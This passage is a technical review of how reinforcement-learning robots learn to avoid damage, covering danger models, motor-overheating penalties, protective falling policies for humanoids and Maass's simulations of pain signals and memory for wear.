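The touches in the Baxter experiment were harmless, so the network learned to predict contact, not damage. The robot also didn't learn movements to avoid the contact, which Sur left to future work. *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation* describes a system from the Swiss university EPFL that comes closer to predicting damage. The robot uses camera images and a pain signal for heat to learn which objects may be hot.

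### Intrinsic fear

A warning can also change what a robot learns to do. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) adds a danger model to a deep Q-network to stop it from repeating old mistakes. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s and usually picks the action with the highest value. It learns from a store of recent experience. As it improves, it crashes less often, and records of earlier crashes gradually drop out of the store. Its estimates for the dangerous states then drift until it crashes again. A larger crash penalty doesn't help, because the record of the penalty disappears along with the crash.

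The danger model F(s) estimates the probability of a catastrophe within k steps of state s. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last k states into a danger store and the earlier states of that episode into a safe store. It trains the model on equal numbers of both and doesn't discard the danger states. The model's output then lowers the target towards which the program moves Q(s, a):

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

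The maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′, and λ sets the weight given to the danger. Lipton and colleagues omit γ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

For example, a walking robot is near the top of a staircase, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. A step forward earns 1 point and leads to a state worth 10, so the step's value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Turning away earns no immediate points but also leads to a state worth 10, so the turn's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot chooses to step forward because that has the higher value, and its present state is therefore worth 10.

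Now suppose that the danger model, trained on earlier falls, gives a 60% chance of a fall soon after the step forward, and that λ is 5. The new target for stepping forward is

y = 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 × 0.6 = 7

If each update moves the estimate halfway to its target, the value of stepping forward drops from 10 to 8.5. Turning away, valued at 9, is now the better choice, so the value of the present state drops from 10 to 9, even though the robot has not fallen this time. The drop then spreads back to earlier states, as it would after an actual damage penalty.

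Lipton and colleagues tested the method on two toy problems and three Atari games. In one toy problem, an agent earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary network first learned to stop in time, then went back to walking over the edge. With k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a danger model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The other toy problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, showed that the warning has to come early enough. With a small k, some agents kept failing because the danger model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. The team therefore used k = 20. They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a danger model, but this did no better than the ordinary network.

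In the Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with a danger model scored higher in all three games. They also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they lost about as many as agents without one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have traded more deaths for points, which is possible whenever danger is only a term subtracted from the reward.

They also proved that the method, given a perfect danger model, lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. With λ = 40 and ε = 1%, that limit is 0.4 out of a possible 1, so the guarantee is loose when λ is large.

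None of these tests involved a robot, and the danger model has to learn from actual catastrophes.

### Danger models since 2025

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, also keep separate stores of safe and unsafe states, but their danger model corrects the robot's actions instead of lowering its reward. Several networks predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. If the policy's action u₀ would reduce the predicted safety too much, the program replaces it with

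u = u₀ + a · max(c − a·u₀, 0) / (‖a‖² + σ²/β)

The vector a points in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest, c is the level that a·u should reach, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and β is a constant. With a single motor, a = 2, c = 2 and u₀ = 0.5, a·u₀ falls short of c by 1. If the networks agree perfectly, the program raises the action to 1, which is just enough to reach c. If σ²/β is 4, the program raises the action only to 0.75. This keeps the robot from relying on a doubtful prediction, but it also weakens the correction in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most.

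The team trained the policy together with these corrections, so it learned to need fewer of them. In simulation, the robot survived random errors in its actions and shoves more often than one trained with PPO alone. The difference was greatest for frequent action errors, where the PPO robot failed almost every time. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. With 50 steps, the danger model was harder to train and intervened too often.

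The way a danger model is trained can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose 1% of a robot's states are truly dangerous, but dangerous states make up half of the training examples, as in the work of Lipton and colleagues. The model then overestimates the odds of danger by a factor of 99. For a state with a true risk of 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 11 to 1, which is a risk of about 92%. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that a danger model should instead match the actual probability of failure, because this avoids unnecessary caution and lets designers weigh safety against performance precisely.

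*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) tests how extra caution affects a failure predictor in 600 simulated runs. One version recognised 96.6% of the samples in its most severe class, collisions, and raised false alarms in 41% of harmless samples. A more cautious version recognised 98.4% but raised false alarms in 80%. By these figures, the more cautious version detected about 24 more collision samples but raised nearly 20,000 more false alarms. The paper recommends the less cautious version for most robots and the other only where a collision would be catastrophic compared with an interruption.

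## Overheating, joint load and falls

The rewards used to train walking robots usually include several penalties for strain on the body, such as high motor torque, joints near their end stops, hard footfalls and collisions between limbs. Overheating and falls are harder to cover with another penalty, because heat builds up over minutes and a fall lasts about a second.

### The reward table of a walking snowman

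In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe a two-legged robot that Disney Research built to look like the snowman from *Frozen*. It is 89 centimetres tall and has a heavy head on a slim neck with small motors. Much of its reward is for imitating an animator's reference motion. The table lists the penalties that protect the body. At every step, the program multiplies each penalty by its weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

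| Term | Penalty before weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | sum of squared torques | 0.001 |
| Joint limits | max(speed towards the limit − 20 × distance to the safety margin, 0), summed over joints | 0.5 standing, 0.2 walking |
| Foot impact | squared jump in each foot's vertical speed, up to a cap | 0.0025 |
| Self-collision | 1 if the feet touch each other | 10 |
| Neck temperature | max(rate of heating − 0.312 × (80 − T), 0), summed over neck motors | 2 |

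The torque penalty grows with the square of the torque, so 10 newton-metres in a joint subtracts 0.1 points and 20 newton-metres subtracts 0.4. A single joint would have to produce 100 newton-metres to subtract as many points as the robot loses when its feet touch.

The joint-limit term takes effect before a joint reaches its limit, unlike the one in *Bridging the Gap*, which stays at zero until the joint has passed a soft limit. Olaf's safety margin begins 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) before the end stop, and the permitted speed shrinks as the joint nears that margin. A joint 0.05 radians from the margin may approach it at 1 radian per second. At the same distance and 2 radians per second, the unweighted penalty is 1.

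Müller and colleagues used the impact term to make the footsteps quieter, and it lowered the average sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run. They also expect it to reduce wear, but did not measure this. They capped the term because the simulator sometimes produces huge jumps in speed that destabilise training. As a side effect, all impacts at or above the cap receive the same penalty.

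Other humanoid projects use similar terms with very different weights. *HuB* (2025), on extreme balancing, subtracts 30 points when a joint leaves its permitted range and only 0.5 when a torque does. In *CLOT* (2026), on whole-body remote control of a humanoid, both limits have a weight of 10 and collisions a weight of 30. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) instead gives joint limits more weight than collisions, with 1.0 for joint limits and 0.1 for each self-collision. Some of the formulas differ, so the weights are only roughly comparable. Still, these differences suggest that designers choose weights for the movement they produce rather than from measurements of what breaks.

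A damage penalty can also have almost no effect if its threshold is too high. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on humanoids that walk and handle objects, penalises contact forces only above 6,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 kilograms. In another team's simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid, the peak force in an unprotected fall averaged about 4,000 newtons. *HLO-AMP* also gives the robot 5 points for every step it stays in operation, which discourages it from ending the episode early to escape penalties.

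### How a motor heats up

Current flowing through a motor's windings produces heat, and the motor loses heat to its surroundings. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, give the usual simple model:

C · dT/dt = I²R − (T − Tₐ)/H

T is the motor's temperature, Tₐ is the temperature of its surroundings, I is the current and R is the electrical resistance of the windings. C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree. H is the thermal resistance, which is how many degrees hotter than its surroundings the motor must be to lose one watt. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat produced.

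Take a motor that turns 40 watts into heat, with a thermal resistance of 2 kelvin per watt, in a room at 25 °C. It will level off 80 degrees above the room, at 105 °C. The time constant, C × H, determines how quickly it gets there. If that is 300 seconds, the temperature after t seconds is

T = 105 − 80e^(−t/300)

which reaches a limit of 80 °C after 300 × ln(80/25), or about 350 seconds. At 27.5 watts the motor would level off exactly at the limit, and that takes only 17% less torque. A small reduction is therefore enough if the robot keeps it up.

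A penalty on momentary torque doesn't account for heat already in the motor. Suppose the robot doubles its torque for 10 seconds, which raises the loss to 160 watts. A motor at 25 °C warms to about 35 °C, which is harmless, but one at 75 °C warms to about 84 °C and exceeds the limit. The torque penalty is the same in both cases, and a policy that receives only joint angles and speeds can't distinguish them. It must either limit torque even when the motor is cold or risk overheating the motor when it is hot. The policy needs the temperature as an input to use full torque only when that is safe.

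Summing squared torques over all joints also ignores how the heat is divided among the motors. Two of these motors that each lose 20 watts level off at 65 °C. If one loses 40 watts and the other none, the sum is the same, but the first motor heats up toward 105 °C.

Even with a temperature input, discounting in ordinary training would give almost no weight to overheating 350 seconds away, which is about 17,500 steps for a policy that acts 50 times a second. Training episodes also often last only about 20 seconds, during which the motor in the example warms by 5 degrees.

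The simple model also has limits. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid arm, notes that under high loads heat builds up faster than it can spread into the arm's structure, so a short overload needs a separate limit. In a compact robot, neighbouring motors also warm each other. Qian and colleagues therefore use a model of their four-legged robot that covers all twelve motors, the computer and the surrounding air.

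### Robots trained to stay cool

Olaf's temperature term deals with the delay by penalising the rate of heating, so it responds to a change in torque within one step. The allowed rate falls as the motor gets hotter. At 75 °C the limit is 0.312 × 5, or about 1.6 degrees per second, and at 80 °C it is zero. Above 80 °C the motor has to cool to avoid the penalty. The policy also receives the temperatures, with any value below 70 °C replaced by 70.

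The team tested the neck by having Olaf look up and slowly turn its head from side to side. With a policy trained without the temperature term, the neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test to protect it. With the term, the robot repeated the motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. Near the limit, the policy moved the head towards a level position, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. This made the pose less accurate, with an average joint error of 0.14 radians (8 degrees) at the end.

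Qian and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with a limit of 60 °C. They started many training episodes with the motors already near that limit, because an episode was too short to heat them. After training, the robot walked with its body higher and its legs better placed to turn torque into upward force. Its feet pushed on the ground about as hard as before, but its motors needed less torque.

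This policy stayed cautious even when its motors were cool. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, found that further training of such a policy on rough terrain made the robot stand still, as robots under too heavy a penalty do. They instead left a normal walking policy unchanged and trained a second one to add corrections to its commands. The second policy receives the motor temperatures and loses reward for large corrections. It also loses reward for heating, multiplied by a factor that is about 0.03 at 50 °C, 0.17 at 55 °C and 1 at 60 °C. (This follows the team's description; the printed formula has a minimum where a maximum is needed.)

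In simulation with cool motors, the robot climbed stairs and slopes about as well with the combined policy as with the normal one. When the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated in about 70% of runs with the normal policy and in fewer than 10% with the combined one. But with the combined policy, the robot strayed from its planned path in about 70% of runs on stairs and 45% on slopes, because it turned away from the commanded heading to limit heating.

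Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a heat-saving policy that has no temperature input. Their program averages squared torque and joint speed over about a second, then calculates the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking that way. For the motor in the example, this is simply 25 + 2 × 40 = 105 °C, and it changes as soon as the torque does. The program rescales each predicted temperature T to

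x = max(0, (T − 40)/40)

and combines the twelve values into the penalty

((x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰)/12)^(1/20)

The high exponent makes the result depend mostly on the hottest motor. With one motor at 80 °C and eleven at 40 °C, the result is 0.88, whereas a plain average would give 0.08.

The table gives the results on real robots. The loads, routes and room temperatures differ between rows, so only the two results in the same row can be compared.

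| Test | Trained without heat terms | Trained with heat terms |
|---|---|---|
| A1 on flat ground, 3 kg load | overheated after about 7 min | over 26 min, until the battery was empty |
| A1 on grass, cobbles, slopes and stairs, 3 kg load | overheated after about 5 min, less than halfway | finished the 650 m route in about 13 min |
| Unitree Go2 on flat ground, 5 kg load | shut down after 19 min | 174 min, until the battery was empty |
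| Go2 on a factory circuit with stairs, no load | shut down after 111 min | 193 min, until the battery was empty |

The ninefold gain in the third row overstates the benefit of predicting temperatures. Ségas and colleagues also trained a policy with the strongest squared-torque penalty that still let the robot learn to walk on all terrains. In simulation with a 5-kilogram load, the hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C under the ordinary policy, 80 °C under the torque penalty and 72 °C under the heat-saving policy. The Go2 shuts down at about 86 °C, so the torque penalty alone would have kept it walking, though with a smaller margin than the heat-saving policy. The team did not test the torque-penalty policy on the real robot.

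A heavy enough torque penalty can therefore prevent overheating during steady walking, and predicting the final temperature leaves a larger margin. Neither method lets the robot respond to a motor that is already hot. On the flat route, the heat-saving Go2 finished 14 °C below its limit in a room at 26 °C. A motor's final temperature rises at least as much as the surrounding air temperature, so the margin would be gone at about 40 °C, and the policy would not change its gait because it has no temperature input.

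### Motors that switch themselves off

Most robots already have a simpler protection against heat in their firmware, the software built into the motor or its controller. The manual for a small servo motor, Robotis' *dx 113*, gives a preset limit of 85 °C. Motors in this family cut their torque when they overheat, and according to another Robotis manual, the torque stays off even after conditions return to normal. Engineered Arts' *Can prevent a robot joint from moving* describes a version that estimates temperature from a model of heating and cooling and can stop a joint when the estimate reaches a threshold.

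Such a cut-off works with any policy, including one that wasn't trained to limit heat. It also catches faults that a simulation may leave out. Engineered Arts lists hardware malfunctions and a badly configured motor driver among the possible reasons for a stop.

On a walking robot, however, the motor that gets too hot is often one that holds the body up. In the forum post *Thermal shutdown*, Lasca described a four-legged Unitree Go1 that repeatedly shut down while carrying up to 2 kilograms, once on an 18-degree day. Each time, the robot could no longer stand and had to cool for 15 to 30 minutes before its owner could restart it.

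Some controllers reduce the current before cutting it off. Phidgets' *Template:DCMotor Errors* describes a current limit that falls steadily between 75 °C and 90 °C. In its example, 17% less torque would be enough to hold the motor at 80 °C. This suits a wheel, which only turns more slowly, but a knee that loses 17% of its torque in mid-step may buckle. Unlike a controller for a single motor, a trained policy can spread the load over other joints or straighten the legs.

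A robot that has learned to avoid overheating still needs the cut-off. Motors overheated in some simulated runs of Wan and colleagues' policy, and a trained policy is not guaranteed to work in conditions that differ from its training. The policy and the cut-off work best together, with the policy keeping the motors away from the limit and the firmware stopping them if the policy fails.

### Recognising a fall in time

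Once a fall is certain, a walking policy can harm the robot because it keeps producing walking motions, with violent corrections that add to the load on the joints. Several teams therefore train a separate policy for falling, and the robot needs a signal to switch to it.

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to give this signal on the Unitree G1. The network uses the tilt of the pelvis, the body's rotation speed and the angles and speeds of all joints. It also keeps a memory of earlier readings, which helps it distinguish a brief wobble from a loss of balance. The team simulated 81,920 runs in which pushes, slips, trips, delays or faulty sensors disturbed the walking policy. In each run that ended in a fall, they labelled the first two-thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. They left out the period in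 between because it is unclear whether the robot could still recover.

With the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, the network warned of a fall 0.41 seconds before impact on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds extended the warning to 0.70 seconds but raised the error rate to 0.16%. At 180,000 classifications an hour, even a 0.06% error rate would mean about 108 false alarms, and one is enough to make the robot drop to the ground. Ordinary walking should cause fewer false alarms than these disturbed runs, and the network raised none in controlled pushes of the real robot.

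The labels record that the walking policy failed, but another policy might not have. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, take this into account for humanoids that do flips. They trained one policy to complete the flip, one to abort it and land on the feet, and one to fall with little damage. Two danger models estimate how likely the first two policies are to avoid a fall over a short period. The robot continues the flip while the estimate for the first policy is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the estimate for the second is above 0.87, and uses the falling policy if it is not. It can't return to a more ambitious policy during the same flip.

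The team compared the three policies in simulated front flips by a G1. With four times the normal random variation in conditions, the head hit something in 62% of runs with the flip policy, 17% with the abort policy and 4% with the protective fall. Under normal variation, the flip policy always succeeded without head or hand contact, while the protective fall led to hand impacts in 4% of runs. A protective fall can therefore cause damage when it isn't needed.

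### Which parts may hit the ground

Meng and colleagues score a fall mainly by the force on each body part beyond that part's own weight. They multiply this excess by 1,000 for the head and hands, by 1 for the shins and shoulders, and by 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. The weights reflect what a part costs to replace and how badly the robot needs it. The contact penalty is

average weighted force + 0.3 × largest weighted force

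where the average covers all parts that are touching something. An excess of 1,000 newtons on one elbow gives 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 650. If both elbows share the load, the penalty drops to 250 + 0.3 × 250 = 325, so the robot learns to spread the impact. A touch of 50 newtons on the head scores 65,000.

Because the penalty depends on the average force, the robot can lower it without softening the hardest impact. If one elbow still takes the full 1,000 newtons but the torso also rests lightly on the ground, the average is halved and the penalty falls from 650 to 400. Further penalties for high forces inside the joints and for torques above the motors' ratings make this loophole less useful.

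In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) set milder weights for another Disney robot, based on where earlier falls had damaged it: 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs. They square the weighted force, so a blow to the head counts 16 times as much as an equal blow to the pelvis. To test the weights, they gave a battery on the robot's back a weight of 5 and every other part 1. In simulated falls, the 95th-percentile force on the battery dropped from 3,322 to 811 newtons, and in most falls nothing hit the battery. However, the robot ended farther from the final pose the user had chosen.

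Researchers disagree on which parts of the G1 to sacrifice in a fall. With Meng and colleagues' weights, the robot uses its torso as a shield and turns to land on it in sideways falls. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shi, Lyu and Wang count the torso among the critical parts because it contains expensive devices. They also argue that a robot has no expendable limbs, since one broken wrist or knee can put it out of service until someone repairs it.

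The robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the impact over several joints. An earlier version of the reward function directly rewarded bracing with the arms, and the robot pushed them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The final version penalises contact forces, excessive torques and joints that run into their end stops, without prescribing a posture.

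### Simulated and real falls

Meng and colleagues compared their protective policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. The table gives average peaks.

| Response | Contact force (N) | Joint torque (N·m) | Hits on head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Hold a fixed pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Go limp, with damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
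| Protective policy | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure is a 68% reduction in contact force with the protective policy compared with the worst alternative. The reduction is 59%, which is still large, compared with making the robot go limp, which requires no training. The most heavily loaded joint still averaged about 2.5 times its rated torque. Meng and colleagues consider this acceptable because motors of this kind typically withstand short peaks of three to five times their rating.

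In the simulations by Shi and colleagues, the walking policy again caused higher contact forces than holding a fixed pose, and switching the motors off without damping caused the highest. Their own policy caused the lowest contact forces, but it drove the robot's joints into their end stops somewhat harder than holding a fixed pose did, probably because it uses the arms to break the fall.

The evidence from real falls is more limited. Meng and colleagues pushed a G1 from several directions, made it step off a 30-centimetre platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 metres per second. With the protective policy, the largest impulse within any tenth of a second was 286 newton-seconds, 22% less than the 367 when the robot went limp. They measured the impulse by motion capture and did not report the forces on the head, hands or joints. Strauch and colleagues knocked their 16-kilogram robot over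 with a stick, testing ten different final poses, and it remained fully functional without noticeable damage. They did not repeat the falls without the policy, so it is unclear how much damage the policy prevented.

Padding can prevent some fall damage that a control policy alone cannot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protectors learned to turn as it fell so that the padded areas landed first, and it survived repeated falls without structural damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way to do this, so the team had the robot imitate demonstrated falls.

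Falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage, and robots still handle them poorly. Meng and colleagues' policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, because the robot can't see what it is about to hit. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses this with a policy that uses vision to soften the fall and to stand up again on varied terrain.

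## Wear, memory and when a damage signal pays

Rest lets an overheated motor recover but doesn't repair a worn bearing. Two robots of the same model can wear at different rates while doing the same work. A robot could measure how fast its own joints wear by working them hard, and use the result to make them last longer, but the test itself would use up some of their life.

Maass studies this problem in simulation. In his model, the designers set the agent's policy before it gets its body, and the policy never changes, so the agent can adapt only through its current pain signal and its record of earlier ones.

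### Learning the rate of wear

At each step, the work reduces the body's integrity M, which starts at 1:

M′ = M − d/κ

Here d is the wear that the work would cause in a standard body. The wear resistance κ differs from body to body, and the agent can't observe it. A robot with κ = 0.5 wears twice as fast as one with κ = 1, so after work with a total d of 0.05, the fragile robot has lost 10% of its integrity and the sturdy one 5%.

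This difference grows only as the robots wear, and small differences disappear in the noise of the readings. A test that recognises a fragile robot 80% of the time, with 5% false alarms, requires roughly

total d ≥ 2.5σ / |1/κ₁ − 1/κ₂|

where σ is the noise and κ₁ and κ₂ are the two resistances. With σ = 0.1, the total for these robots is about 0.25. By then the fragile robot has lost half its integrity.

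The argument depends on the sensor being coarse. In Maass's most detailed model, of a human knee, everything the agent observes explains at most 4% of the variation in wear resistance. Without noise and differences in sensitivity between bodies, the pain signal alone would explain 63 to 75%. A robot with precise sensors might therefore estimate its wear rate early and plan accordingly.

A company that runs many robots can also learn from the ones that have worn out. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) predicts a robot's remaining life from its loss of positioning accuracy and the severity of its tasks. It tested the method on two simulated fleets of 25 non-identical robots.

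### A ceiling on the pain signal

The pain signal in Maass's model is

s = ℓS/g

multiplied by random noise. The load ℓ depends on the activity, S rises as the body wears, and g varies between bodies. The signal appears only during the activity that causes it, so the agent can tell which activity is responsible. Because S rises with wear, the same job produces a stronger signal in an older body, which is a form of sensitisation.

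In each period, the agent divides its time among the available activities by solving

maximise Σ aⱼyⱼ while Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

where aⱼ is the share of time for activity j, yⱼ its expected output, cⱼ the pain signal on record for it and τ the ceiling. This is a damage constraint, but the agent doesn't know the cost of an activity until it has tried it. Until then, cⱼ is zero. The agent must also produce a minimum output or it loses its work.

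Suppose a robot does one job a month and avoids any job whose recorded damage signal is above a ceiling of 0.4. The heavy job earns 10 points and causes a signal of 0.6, while the light job earns 7 and causes 0.2. In the first month both recorded signals are still zero, so the robot picks the heavy job. In the second month the heavy job's recorded signal is 0.6, which is above the ceiling, so the robot switches to the light one.

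The robot's choice in the third month depends on how long it keeps its readings. If it still has the 0.6 reading, it stays with the light job. If it keeps only the previous month's reading, the heavy job's penalty is back at zero and the robot returns to it, so it alternates between the two. If it deletes each reading before the next decision, it does the heavy job every month, because the ceiling never rules anything out.

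Suppose the robot wears out once its signals add up to 12. If it does only the heavy job, it lasts 20 months and earns 200 points. If it alternates between the two jobs, it lasts 30 months and earns 255. With retention, it lasts 58 months and earns 409, even though it does the lower-scoring job every month after the first.

Adding a third job that earns 9 points and causes a signal of 0.5 makes the effects of forgetting worse. If the robot remembers its past readings, it tries the two harmful jobs and reaches the light one in the third month. If it remembers only the last reading, it alternates between the harmful jobs and never tries the light one. Maass proves that, in general, a binding ceiling moves the agent to the highest-reward activity whose damage signal it doesn't know, whether or not that activity is gentle.

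### What the memory stores

For the agents that learn by reinforcement learning, Maass uses a memory with two records for each activity. One stores the strongest pain signal so far and never fades. The other is a safety record, which grows when the agent does the activity without harm and fades with time. The tendency to avoid an activity is

avoidance = w₁ × peak − w₂ × safety

limited to values between 0 and 1, where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. Similar activities also share part of their records.

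Unlike Feng and Zeng's Nao, an agent can therefore return to an activity that has become harmless. If it leaves the activity for a long time, the safety record fades and the avoidance comes back.

A neural network that keeps learning can forget what it has learned about danger. In *Trial without Error* (2017), agents penalised for catastrophic actions learned to avoid most of them but never stopped completely. In Pong, an agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes, and this number fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero. Lipton and colleagues added the danger store to their network to counter the same kind of forgetting. A fixed policy doesn't forget in this way, but it needs a separate record of new injuries because it can't learn from them.

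### Three conditions

Maass proves, in a simplified model, that a pain signal and a memory can improve an agent's decisions only if the individual agent can't predict the damage, loses little by avoiding it and loses a lot by ignoring it. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee a benefit.

If designers can predict the damage, they can program a schedule in advance. In a toy calculation, an agent runs for 100 steps, and heavy work becomes harmful at a hidden moment, on average at step 50. If that moment is the same for every agent, the best fixed schedule does as well as a signal that reports it. If the moment varies evenly between step 0 and step 100, an agent with the signal scores about 10 points more than one on the best schedule. In both cases, the signal adds 27 to 30 points over always doing heavy work. To set a schedule, designers would have to know which robots will fail, not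 only how many.

The cost of avoidance matters because gentler work usually pays less. Let p be the monthly chance of an incident at first and p⁺ the chance after one incident if the robot carries on as before. If an incident costs L and gentler work, which brings the chance back down to p, costs c per month, switching pays only if

c < (p⁺ − p)L

With p = 1%, p⁺ = 14% and L = 100 points, the robot should switch to the gentler work if doing so loses it fewer than 13 points a month.

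A robot loses little by ignoring damage if it has little reward left to earn. An early version of Maass's simulated planetary rover ran for 960 months but completed all three of its milestones by month 79 at the latest. Every policy earned nearly the same reward, however badly it treated the rover afterwards, and Maass withdrew that version.

### The care robot, the rover and the floor layer

The table compares fixed rules in four simulated worlds. The cautious agent spares its body from the first day without reading any signal. The agent without retention keeps only its latest reading.

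| World | Full effort | Caution only | Signal, no retention | Signal and retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot, months of certified service | 51.5 | 167.5 | 323.3 | 289.2 |
| Rover, months of service | 120 | 301 | 316 | 318 |
| Fleet machine, months of service (maximum 100) | 75 | 86 | 76 | 100 |
| Floor layer, age when the work ends | 55.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

The care robot lifts patients and stays in service until its certification lapses. The pain signal raises its certified service from about 51 to 323 months and roughly quadruples its total output. Adding retention shortens that service by 34 months. The robot has signals from its motors and data on how much each job loads each motor, so it can estimate the damage from jobs it has never done and doesn't need to remember the harmful ones.

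Retention only makes this robot more cautious. The share of time it spends on its gentlest job rises from 5% at full effort to 24% with the signal and 44% with retention. Maass calls the last increase over-protection. The robot also has to meet an output quota, which he took from disability law rather than from measurements of a real care robot, so the exact number of months means little for actual machines.

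The rover's wear follows directly from its load, so the damage is predictable. The damage signal gains 196 months over full effort, and caution alone provides 181 of them. In 87% of simulated lives, the first month shows which motors wear fastest and the order never changes, so later readings add little information about which part to spare.

The floor layer is a simulated worker whose knee wears out from kneeling. With the signal and retention, working life is 4.4 years longer on average than at full effort, and no simulated worker has a shorter one. Without retention, the worker returns to the heavy work 6.6 times on average and gains about a year at most.

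Caution alone keeps the floor layer working even longer, although with less total output. Maass excludes it as a baseline because someone new to the trade doesn't know which work is gentlest. This is reasonable for a person but less so for a robot, because the manufacturer can measure the load of each job before selling the robot. Compared with caution alone, the signal still nearly doubles the care robot's service life, but it lengthens the rover's by only 5%.

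### Avoidance without a damage penalty

Maass built the fleet to test his three conditions, after recording his prediction that it would need both the signal and retention. Each machine chooses among eight kinds of work with almost equal rewards, so it loses little by avoiding one. Each has a hidden defect that makes one kind of work dangerous for it, and nobody can tell which kind before the first incident. After one incident, further ones become much more likely, and the third puts the machine out of service permanently.

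He trained policies for this fleet with PPO, using a reward for output minus a damage penalty of 0.25 times the pain signal. The table gives medians over 18 training runs for each of the four versions. The score counts output and damage the same way for all four.

| Version | Share of machines written off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Without the signal | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Without retention | 0.53 | 0.50 |
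| Without the damage penalty | 0.09 | 0.79 |

Removing either the signal or retention more than triples the losses, while removing the damage penalty makes no clear difference. Without the penalty, the share of machines lost fell from 0.15 to 0.09, but that drop is well within the variation between runs, and in a separate comparison the agents without a penalty lost 0.24 of their machines.

The explicit pain penalty is unnecessary because a machine that is out of service earns nothing more. A machine that earns 0.8 points a month and has 60 months left would lose 48 points of future work if it went out of service, whereas a pain signal of 1 subtracts only 0.25 points. Training for output alone is therefore enough to produce avoidance, provided the policy can detect an incident and remember it.

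Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, formalize this argument for an ideal agent that knows how its environment works and receives no reward after death. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all rewards are negative, it seeks such an action, for the same reason that an energy penalty can make a crash attractive. The fleet's self-protection likewise depends on its work having positive value.

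To find out when an explicit penalty does matter, Maass kept machines in service however many incidents they had. The incidents still produced pain signals but no longer reduced output. Over the ten months after the first incident, agents without a penalty did 15% more of the kind of work that had injured them than of the other kinds. Agents with the penalty did 3% more, but their scores were lower. A damage penalty is therefore useful if damage doesn't reduce the robot's task reward, for example because the owner pays for repairs.

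In the same measurements, the trained machines apparently survived mainly by working less, not by avoiding the kind of work that had injured them. Even where a third incident ended a machine's service, after the first incident the machines took on the harmful kind of work about as much as the other kinds (0.074 against 0.073 on the paper's exposure scale). Both figures are far below the 0.12 to 0.14 for agents that received no penalty for damage. A simple hand-written rule that permanently avoids the harmful work lost no machines.

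Training was also unreliable. Only 8 of the 18 runs with the full system kept losses below 0.15, the level Maass had set in advance as protective. With PPO's default amount of random exploration, the median loss was 0.38.

### How realistic the fleet is

All these results come from simulation, and Maass constructed the fleet's task economy himself. He expects the benefit to shrink if the eight kinds of work differ more in pay, because avoiding one would then mean giving up more pay.

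The risk of repeated incidents is based on data from hard drives, not robots. In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso analysed more than 100,000 drives at Google. In the 60 days after its first scan error, a drive was 39 times as likely to fail as a drive without one. After a drive first replaced a damaged sector with a spare, the factor was over 14. The main fleet simulation uses a factor of 14.

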